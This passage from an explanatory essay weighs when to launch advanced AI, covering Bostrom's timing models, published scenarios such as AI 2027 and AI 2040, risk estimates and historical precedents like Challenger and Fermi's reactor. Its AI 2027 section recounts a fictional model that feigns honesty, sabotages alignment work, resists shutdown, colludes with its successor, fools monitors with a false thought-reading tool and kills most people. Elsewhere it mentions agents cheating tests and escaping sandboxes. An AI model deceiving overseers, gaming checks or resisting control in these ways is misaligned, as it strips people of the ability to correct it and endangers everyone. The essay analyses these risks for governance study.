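Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Critics object that extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, and that many people alive today care about this. Bostrom leaves this question to later work and states that his results do not support any particular policy. He also notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if the delays made extinction less likely.

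Giving some weight to the future makes it worth waiting considerably longer. In the simplest model, if civilisation's chance of a good outcome matters as much as the chance for people alive today, the best time to launch is after about 11 years, at a risk of about 5 per cent. If civilisation's chance matters ten times as much, the best time is after about 19 years, at a risk of just over 1 per cent. Even someone who weighs the two equally would therefore reject a launch at a risk of 11 per cent.

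Another objection is about consent. A heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a developer would risk everyone's life, including those of healthy children and people who would refuse. A defender of the surgery comparison can reply that waiting also affects people without their consent, since some who would have accepted the risk will die before the launch. Governments also make many decisions that not everyone accepts, but that supports letting a public body decide and doesn't give a private company the right to choose for everyone.

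People would also choose different dates. In the simplest model, with the same 50 per cent starting risk, someone with about 10 years left to live would do best to launch after two years, at a risk of 33 per cent. Someone with 70 years left would wait about ten years, until the risk was 7 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the badly off would favour an earlier launch, since old, ill and poor people have less to lose and may not be able to wait. Someone who thinks life beyond 70 adds little would prefer a later launch, but Bostrom doubts this view, partly because it may confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it today.

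Under the go/no-go calculation, a launch could raise life expectancy even if it were certain to kill 97 per cent of people. Bostrom allows this reading in a footnote, where the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that the launch would kill. If the other 3 per cent lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, compared with 40 if nobody launched. Most people would consider such a launch an atrocity. Yet a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone gives the same average and is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

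Defenders can reply that the calculation measures only life expectancy, and that raising life expectancy does not make a launch acceptable. Bostrom's later models give less weight to very long lives, and his allowance for risk would on its own lower the limit from 97 per cent to about 93. Deliberately killing people may also be wrong in a way that taking a shared risk is not. These replies explain how someone can use the model without endorsing mass murder, but the difficulty remains, because the later models still imply that some launches with a 20 or 30 per cent chance of killing everyone should go ahead. Anyone who would refuse to kill a quarter of the population to extend the lives of the rest needs a reason to accept the equivalent gamble.

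Bostrom also assumes in his models that everyone would benefit from a successful launch. If only rich people or the citizens of one country received the treatments, most people would face the same risk for a much smaller reward. He adds that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable, but his models leave out fates worse than death.

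### Is faster growth worth the risk?

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in 2024. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The decision depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people become richer. The planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

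Suppose, for example, that AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that people keep their higher incomes after the planner switches it off. At today's income, people value a year of life at six times what they earn in a year. The planner should stop when another year's growth would add less to people's wellbeing than the 1 per cent risk of extinction would subtract.

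If every doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Incomes rise about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If each doubling is instead worth half as much as the one before, the planner stops after about 4.5 years, with incomes up by 57 per cent and a total risk of about 4 per cent. In that case, even unlimited wealth would improve people's lives by only a sixth, so it could not justify a risk of extinction above about 14 per cent.

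The best argument for launching early is that AI could lengthen lives through medicine, rather than that it could make people richer. Extra years do not lose their value as extra income does, because each one is a new year in which to enjoy an income. If AI doubled people's lifespans and they valued every year equally, it could justify a risk of up to 50 per cent even if it made nobody richer.

The best length of pause therefore depends partly on whether people could live much longer without superintelligence. Suppose other medical advances had already reduced mortality to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch. In the scenario that starts at a 50 per cent risk, the best pause would then last 6.3 years instead of 1.3, or about 15 years at a lower discount rate of 1.5 per cent. Bostrom considers such rapid improvement unlikely, because new treatments need long trials and take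 years to reach most of the world. Critics reply that he treats it as a special case and doesn't estimate how likely it is over the next few decades. Even a good chance of such advances would reduce the harm from waiting, especially for younger people.

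## What do the written scenarios say about each path?

A timing model reduces a launch to a few numbers, such as how fast the risk falls each year. It leaves out who makes the decision, what evidence they have and what their rivals do next. Several groups have tried to supply these details by writing scenarios, which are imagined histories of the coming years.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote for the AI Futures Project, is the best-known scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to a decision in October 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI systems kill almost everyone and another in which people stay in control.

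### The decision in *AI 2027*

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a model better than any person at AI research. About 300,000 copies work at roughly 50 times human thinking speed. They still have to wait for experiments to run, but the company makes about a year's worth of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. DeepCent, a Chinese company, is two months behind.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it learned to appear honest elsewhere. It wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It doesn't need to escape, because OpenBrain relies on it to design the next model, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4's aims.

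OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious of Agent-4 when adding random noise to its workings improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Probes that look for particular ideas inside the model suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The researchers have also deliberately built misaligned models and found that their training methods would not reliably detect or correct the misalignment.

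None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. The probes give false alarms, and the experiments with other models show only that OpenBrain could miss a fault. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, return to the older Agent-3 and build a weaker system that people can understand. Other staff reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could give China the lead. After someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government joins the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

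The laboratory in the earlier example also suspects a fault in its model and has a rival close behind. But its lead is six months, whereas OpenBrain's is two, and OpenBrain already depends on the suspect model for its research and computer security.

### What happens if OpenBrain continues?

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Staff adjust Agent-4's written rules and retrain it a little, which removes the warning signs without fixing the underlying fault. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and by November OpenBrain is using the new model internally. The older models that monitor Agent-5 cannot keep up with it, and Agent-4 sides with Agent-5.

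Agent-5 then gives the committee reasons to trust it. For example, it supplies a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that works in every test but falsely reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. China, now three months behind and worried about misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The US president refuses because his side is winning. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month when people could have kept control.

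Life seems to improve for the next two years, as Agent-5 gives good advice, new medicines arrive every week and poverty falls. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own country's armed forces that the other side is building terrible weapons, and both countries let AI run a rapidly growing network of robot factories. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both AIs with a shared successor, without realising that it has been designed by the AIs to serve the AIs' own interests. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion. Grey and Segerie call this kind of failure a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems aligned until it is capable enough to reveal other priorities.

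### What happens if it slows down?

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts directly, so the copies have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can check. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work and get contradictory answers. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to understand the inside of an AI model and has hidden this from them. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

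OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. It speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and would soon notice any plotting. By January 2028, a larger team has used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned.

By December 2027 OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the delay. To protect the company, the US government has closed the AI projects of its five nearest American rivals and sold OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, about five times DeepCent's. OpenBrain regains the lead and builds an aligned superintelligence in April 2028, although some of its researchers beg for more time.

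People survive, but the Oversight Committee now controls the systems that the government and armed forces depend on. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee returns that power to voters.

### Which assumptions separate the endings?

Only two committee members have to change their votes to turn one story into the other. But the vote saves people only because Agent-4 does not stop OpenBrain from shutting it down, researchers find a way to align its replacement within about three months, and the government acts quickly enough to make up for the delay.

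AI Futures Project later questioned the first of these in a variant of the story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's computer security, so it would have ways to resist. But it might be much better at research than at office politics, and the committee could cut off the shared memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision.

The variant also gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals that are only a month behind. In the original story, OpenBrain spends October training a model weaker than the one it had in September. If its lead had been only a month, its rivals would have caught up before Safer-1 had done any useful work.

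The outcome of slowing down depends most on how fast the alignment work goes. If it took two years instead of three months, DeepCent could finish first with a misaligned system, and slowing down might end as badly as racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

The race ending depends on the pessimistic assumption that a few quick fixes hide the fault without removing it. If the fixes had worked, the same 6–4 vote to continue could have led to an aligned Agent-5. *AI 2027* describes in detail how training might produce a model like Agent-4, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what goals early general AI would have.

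### How likely is a detailed story?

Every step added to a scenario makes it less likely. Suppose an ending needs five things to happen, and each has a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is about 17 per cent. Readers can easily overlook this because details make a story more vivid and easier to believe.

An outcome can be likely even if each story about it is unlikely, because several stories may end the same way. Doubting that an AI would use biological weapons rules out only one method of killing people, and a system that controlled armies and factories would have others. It is a much stronger objection to doubt that training would produce a model like Agent-4, since everything that goes wrong after the vote follows from having such a model.

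Kokotajlo and colleagues tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 people. Such testing helps find steps that make no sense, but it cannot show how often a real committee would vote to continue or whether a real model would give itself away under questioning.

The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They also wanted a more hopeful ending, so they wrote one from roughly the same starting point and revised it several times. The second ending shows that they could imagine people keeping control after slowing down, but it is little evidence that slowing down would work. They think the committee would be right to slow down, but they do not recommend either ending as a plan.

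### Has the pace held up?

Kokotajlo and colleagues were more confident in their forecasts through 2026, which extend existing trends, than in the later ones. They thought progress during 2027 might be up to five times faster or slower than in the story. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for general AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

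The scenario can be roughly checked against data for late 2026. In the scenario, AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress by January 2027. Based on its estimate that algorithms account for about half of all AI progress and computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, accounts for the rest, overall progress roughly doubles. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic in October 2026 was 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures are close, although METR's is uncertain and covers only one company.

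Scott Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). He co-wrote the scenario, so he is not a neutral judge. *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, but the same group's next scenario puts it in 2030 if governments do not intervene.

The assumption about rivals has held up less well. *AI 2027* puts the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but by the start of 2026 several real companies were competing closely for the lead. A shorter lead matters more to a developer deciding whether to slow down than whether superintelligence arrives two years late.

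### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, rate each response on four dangers, including lock-in, where the world becomes stuck with harmful values or a permanent dictatorship.

| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
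|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The United States races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Leave companies mostly free to develop AI | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Slow each other down by threatening to damage rival projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

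A national project would keep powerful models away from terrorists, so its rating for misuse is low. But it would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, build systems that people can control, and then turn its lead into a decisive advantage without becoming a dictatorship. Barnett and Scher think some of these tasks are so difficult that attempting the project would be unacceptably dangerous.

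Barnett and Scher think the light-touch approach cannot last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces, and companies will probably publish models that could help people make biological weapons. Barnett and Scher expect such weapons to remain much easier to use than to defend against, though some writers hope that better defences would solve this problem.

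The threat of sabotage, which resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, can slow AI development only while projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists but exposed enough for rival states to watch and attack.

A halt has the lowest or joint-lowest rating for every danger, so it comes out best however a reader weighs war against loss of control. The ratings describe a halt that governments have already put in place. They do not include the difficulty of doing so, which Barnett and Scher list as a drawback. A failed attempt might leave the world in one of the other three situations, perhaps with less trust between countries. The table is a good argument for wanting a halt, but it does not show how much a government should risk to get one.

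Barnett and Scher also accept that a halt is an incomplete strategy, because they expect development to resume eventually. Scher and colleagues later drafted the agreement meant to make a halt possible.

Both endings of *AI 2027* resemble the US national project, since the government works with one leading company, OpenBrain, to beat China. Barnett and Scher rate that path as high risk for loss of control, but one of the endings avoids it. That ending depends on OpenBrain aligning its system within months, while Barnett and Scher think the understanding needed for alignment could take decades.

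### A deal before superintelligence

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation, and the project calls it the "least bad plan" it knows of. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its message is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

In this scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. The United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI and check each other's compliance. People use the delay from 2030 to 2040 to solve alignment, share the power that comes from AI more widely and keep their decisions reversible, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans have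 paid work.

*AI 2040* differs from *AI 2027* mainly because of the deal. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, neither country trusts the other enough to agree on a joint slowdown, so OpenBrain has only a few months to work on alignment before it must speed up again. In *AI 2040*, both countries hold back and researchers have years, so the story could still end well even if alignment were much harder than it is in *AI 2027*.

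Plan A therefore relies less on rapid technical success and more on politicians. One reader of the group's announcement objected that the plan seems to assume American leaders will, by 2028, see AI as a race to superintelligence that they must settle with China. The reader thought a government with that view would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them private. *AI 2027* includes a partial takeover, which is one reason its Oversight Committee ends up with so much power.

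*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* lists racing, sabotage, a slowdown and a complete shutdown as the alternatives to Plan A open to leaders in the scenario. A shutdown might be safer than Plan A while it lasted. But if it collapsed after ten years, countries could be back in a race, whereas under Plan A they would have spent the decade learning to control increasingly capable systems.

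Governments may not follow the order in the story. Shortly after publishing it, the AI Futures Project suggested that the United States might be wise to regulate its own companies first, then try to extend the rules to other countries. Domestic limits would also slow China somewhat, because its companies would have less to copy.

### What if AI stops improving?

*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a much less alarming scenario called "Plateau". Developers run short of useful training data, and models still make basic reasoning mistakes and learn to cheat the automatic checks on their work. American investment stalls. By 2027 developers have turned to smaller, cheaper models for particular languages and communities, and general AI does not arrive.

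In that world, AI progress would stall before the technology became dangerous enough to require a treaty or a solution to alignment for superintelligence. The laboratory would not have to choose between racing and waiting, because its rivals would be stuck at the same level. Researchers could take as long as they needed to make existing models reliable.

The early part of this story has already turned out differently. Agents did learn to cheat their tests, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed, but the capabilities METR measured were still growing rapidly in November 2026. AI could still reach a limit later, but if it did so at the near-general stage, the laboratory would still have a model it could not trust, with much more time to study it.

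### Estimates of the risk on each path

Barnett and Scher give ratings instead of probabilities, and *AI 2027* does not say how likely each ending is. The AI Futures Project and Kokotajlo have given figures for three paths.

| Path | Estimated risk | Who gave the figure, and how |
|---|---|---|
| American companies develop AI at full speed | 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover | AI Futures Project, as an example of what risk assessors might conclude |
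| The US government limits the risk each company may take, while staying ahead of China | About 40% chance of irreversible AI takeover | AI Futures Project, in the same example |
| The United States and China carry out Plan A | About 15% chance of catastrophe | Kokotajlo, as a personal judgement in an interview |

The first two figures cover the transition that Gan modelled, which takes 18 months at full speed. Neither figure comes from a model or a survey, and the group was highly uncertain about how fast AI would improve and how hard alignment would be. Gan's estimates of what a pause could achieve start from the same 75 per cent, so they do not independently support it.

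The 40 per cent figure also depends on how long the transition takes. At the proposed limit of about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies, the total reaches 40 per cent after about 17 months. If the limits stretched the transition to 30 months, the total would be about 60 per cent. To keep it at 40 per cent over that period, each company would have to stay below roughly 0.6 per cent a month.

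Kokotajlo's figure comes from an interview recorded in late July 2026, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) also summarise. He put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at only 5 to 20 per cent. If all the figures are taken at face value, and catastrophe and takeover are treated as the same thing, making Plan A ten percentage points more likely would reduce the total risk by 6 points if it replaced full-speed development, or by 2.5 points if it replaced the American limits. Full speed is the only one of the three paths that the laboratory could take without a government's help.

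## What do historical precedents support?

Nobody has yet made the choices these scenarios describe, but in six earlier cases people had to decide about a dangerous technology before they knew how it would turn out. They pressed ahead with the atomic bomb and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. They suspended some genetic experiments and banned biological weapons. Before starting the first nuclear reactor and testing the first atomic bomb, they tried to establish that doing so was safe.

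A historical case is a good guide to AI only if AI shares whatever decided the outcome. For the first nuclear reactor, the more useful questions are why it stayed under control and whether the developer of a near-general model could rely on the same thing. The reactor and the model are both new and dangerous, but that similarity is little help in deciding how to handle the model.

### The race for the atomic bomb

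The United States and Britain began work on an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about their work and assumed they knew as much as the Americans. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, considers the fear genuine but also self-serving, because Compton wanted the American project to go faster. Until then the American and German projects had been at a similar stage. But that year the Germans decided a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and they kept only a modest research programme.

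The Allies learned this gradually:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but refuses to treat the matter as settled |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, speaks of the race with Germany in the past tense |
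| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific search for the German programme, concludes that Germany has no bomb and will not have one soon |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| July 1945 | The United States tests its first bomb |
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

According to Time, Goudsmit later told a Senate hearing that top German physicists had thought such weapons were "a hundred years away". The British may have known sooner than the table suggests. A 1986 book claimed that their spy Paul Rosbaud had reported the German decision to give up on a bomb, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls the book's revelations thinly documented.

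Groves was cautious because spies who found no German bomb project might have missed one, and a German bomb would have been terrible. But he would have had to be almost certain that there was no race before he stopped acting as though there were one, and he was not that certain until Allied troops had seized the German laboratories. By then the project's purpose had changed. Its leaders had set out to deter a German bomb, but they used their own against Japan, which had none. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, once it was clear that there was no race.

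The laboratory's leaders, who believe their rival is six months away, could make the same mistake and keep hurrying long after the evidence had changed. They would have less excuse than Groves. If there was no German bomb, his haste had mainly wasted money, whereas an AI developer that hurries makes its own launch more dangerous. The leaders could decide in advance what evidence would persuade them that the rival was further behind, and name someone outside the project to judge it.

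The case does not show that rivals are usually far behind. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. American officials also knew from their own work how enormous an effort a bomb required, which made a hidden German project less plausible. An AI developer knows what its own model cost to build, but a rival that can copy or steal may get a similar model for much less.

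### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the booster joints against hot gas. They did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and the forecast was for a night well below freezing.

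NASA officials challenged the advice by telephone, and Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. One of them told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported in June 1986 that the officials who gave final approval had not known about the engineers' initial objection.

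The engineers had stronger evidence than they showed. The commission counted flights both with and without O-ring damage, and found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about one in 300. That evening's discussion had concentrated on the damaged flights, and because one of those had taken place at 75 degrees, temperature seemed to matter little.

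NASA had also reversed the usual burden of proof. Roger Boisjoly, one of those who argued against the launch, testified that the engineers had to show it was unsafe, when reviewers normally asked them to show that a launch was safe. An AI developer can make the same mistake. Nobody can yet prove whether a model still tends to get round its limits, so the laboratory's leaders will probably release it if their engineers must prove that the tendency remains, but will hold it back on the same evidence if the engineers must prove that the tendency is gone.

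Managers and engineers also disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle was. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

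NASA was under pressure to fly more often when it launched Challenger, though it was not racing another developer. It had launched nine missions in 1985 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. Waiting for warmer weather might have delayed the launch by a day or so, while the accident stopped shuttle flights for 32 months.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers had both come to accept some O-ring damage because earlier shuttles had returned safely despite it. She calls this the "normalisation of deviance" and disputes the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. An AI developer could come to treat minor escapes from test environments the same way, with each harmless escape making the next seem more acceptable.

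### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which would copy it as they multiplied. Some feared they might accidentally create a germ that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics, but nobody knew how likely this was. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

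Researchers appear to have respected the request. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should happen next. Their summary statement recommended that most of the work resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and bacteria that could not survive outside them, and researchers would still not do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

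The pause gave researchers time to develop new precautions. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a weakened strain of bacteria that depended on substances it could get only in a laboratory, and the NIH approved it in 1976. The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared.

This is an encouraging precedent for a short halt. Scientists stopped specific experiments, used the time to make them safer, and restarted the less dangerous work first. The laboratory in the example could likewise keep its model off open networks while allowing work on isolated computers.

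However, Berg and his colleagues had several advantages over AI developers. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public money. Genentech, which led the way in commercializing the technique, was founded only in 1976. A pause of several months might make a scientist miss a discovery, but it did not threaten a large industry. Berg argued in a 2008 article for *Nature* that it would be too late for this approach once company scientists dominated a field, and companies already dominate the most advanced AI research.

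The danger also turned out to be small, so Asilomar is weak evidence that the scientists' precautions would have contained a serious one. It does show that scientists can agree to pause and keep to the agreement, but support began to fade even with so little at stake. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was arguing against the restrictions by the time of the conference.

### The ban on biological weapons

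President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He called their consequences "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". American officials also thought the country could do without them because it had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling them.

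The governments that negotiated the treaty knew it provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme, hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian research organisation. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the real cause only in 1992. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site. Western governments had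 suspected the truth, but they learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention strongly supports the worry that a rival will secretly break a halt. A Soviet factory could claim to be making vaccines or pesticides because much of the equipment was the same, and a small stock of bacteria could grow into a large one. Inspectors can find large chip clusters much more easily than research, so an AI treaty could control large training runs better than the convention controlled biological weapons, but it might do little better at controlling research.

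Despite the Soviet violation, the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that held back from building superintelligence while its rival secretly built one might have no comparable deterrent. It would therefore need confidence in its inspectors before it stopped, whereas Nixon could renounce biological weapons without that assurance.

Sverdlovsk also suggests that a secret AI project would be more dangerous than an open one. The Soviet Union could not ask other countries for help without admitting it had broken the treaty, so it lied to its own doctors and citizens. A government that secretly built a forbidden AI would have the same reason to hide an accident.

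### Fermi's first reactor

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite blocks and uranium beneath the stands of a disused football stadium in Chicago. When a uranium nucleus splits it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1.

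Fermi could measure how close the pile was to this limit without crossing it. Below the limit, a steady source of neutrons produces a total of about

1 / (1 − k)

times as many as it supplies. This comes to ten times as many if k is 0.9 and a hundred times as many if k is 0.99. The physicists measured the neutrons as they added layers to the pile, so they could predict which layer would bring it to the limit. They had already learned from about 30 smaller piles, none of which could sustain a reaction.

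*The First Pile*, the official account by Allardice and Trapnell, describes how Fermi's team controlled the reaction with rods covered in cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. George Weil pulled the last rod out by hand, a short distance at a time. Before each move, Fermi predicted where the neutron count would level off, and afterwards he compared the result with his prediction. Another rod would drop in automatically if the count rose too high. A third hung from a rope, which a physicist stood ready to cut with an axe. Three men above the pile had a cadmium solution to pour over it if everything else failed.

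In the late morning the automatic rod dropped because someone had set its trigger too low. Fermi sent everyone to lunch. They resumed in the afternoon, and at 3.25 the count began to rise without levelling off. He let the reactor run for 28 minutes at about half a watt, then shut it down.

Delayed neutrons made Fermi's experiment much safer. In his pile k reached only about 1.0006, but the reaction would still have doubled every second or two if all the neutrons had appeared at once. About 0.65 per cent of them appear seconds or even a minute later, and the reaction can't grow without them as long as k stays below about 1.0065. The power therefore doubled only about every two minutes, and would have taken some 22 minutes to rise from half a watt to a kilowatt. Physicists had discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, so Fermi could plan on having time to act.

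This is the best historical example of safe completion. But the laboratory's engineers have no equivalent of k for measuring how close their model is to escaping control, and no law of nature ensures that trouble would build up slowly. METR's time horizon measures how much a model can do, not how safely it will behave.

The engineers could still copy Fermi's method. Each time, before giving the model more access or more time to work alone, they could write down how they expected it to behave, then reverse the change if they were wrong. One clear mistake would show that they did not understand the model well enough to continue, though several correct predictions would not prove that the next would be correct.

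Fermi's team was less careful about where it built the reactor. Compton had planned to put it in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute delayed construction there, so he approved the stadium instead. He did not ask the president of the University of Chicago, because he thought the president would have to refuse. No one asked the people who lived nearby either. Fermi's careful physics protected them, but the wartime race had led Compton to run the experiment in the middle of a city.

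### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat more air and keep the reaction going until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead Los Alamos, took the question to Arthur Compton. Meanwhile the physicist Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview quoted in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023).

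The best-known calculation, Los Alamos report LA-602 by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 14 August 1946. That is 13 months after Trinity, the first bomb test, so nobody could have relied on the report when deciding to go ahead. Wellerstein writes in a post on Restricted Data that the earlier reasoning was probably similar, but he is not certain.

The report compares the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The safety factor is

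energy lost / energy gained,

and the reaction dies out if this is above 1. Where they were unsure, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose the more dangerous assumption. For example, one version of the calculation assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6.

It came that low only at roughly 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. To sustain the reaction, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across to that temperature. On the report's figures, this would have taken the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear material, compared with the kilogram or so that fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

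In the report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still considered further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation from first principles. The group reached essentially the same conclusion, according to a comment by Wellerstein that Horgan published.

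### Was there an agreed limit on the risk?

A popular story that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. According to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and the same discrepancy appears in other accounts.

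Bethe rejected the story in 1976, writing that there had never been any such probability because ignition was impossible. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled a rule that set no numerical threshold and required that the bomb never be built unless the calculations showed reliably that it could not explode the air or the sea.

Bethe's earlier statements were less definite. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that igniting the atmosphere seemed "extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken". In October 1945 Teller wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the earlier doubt to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe.

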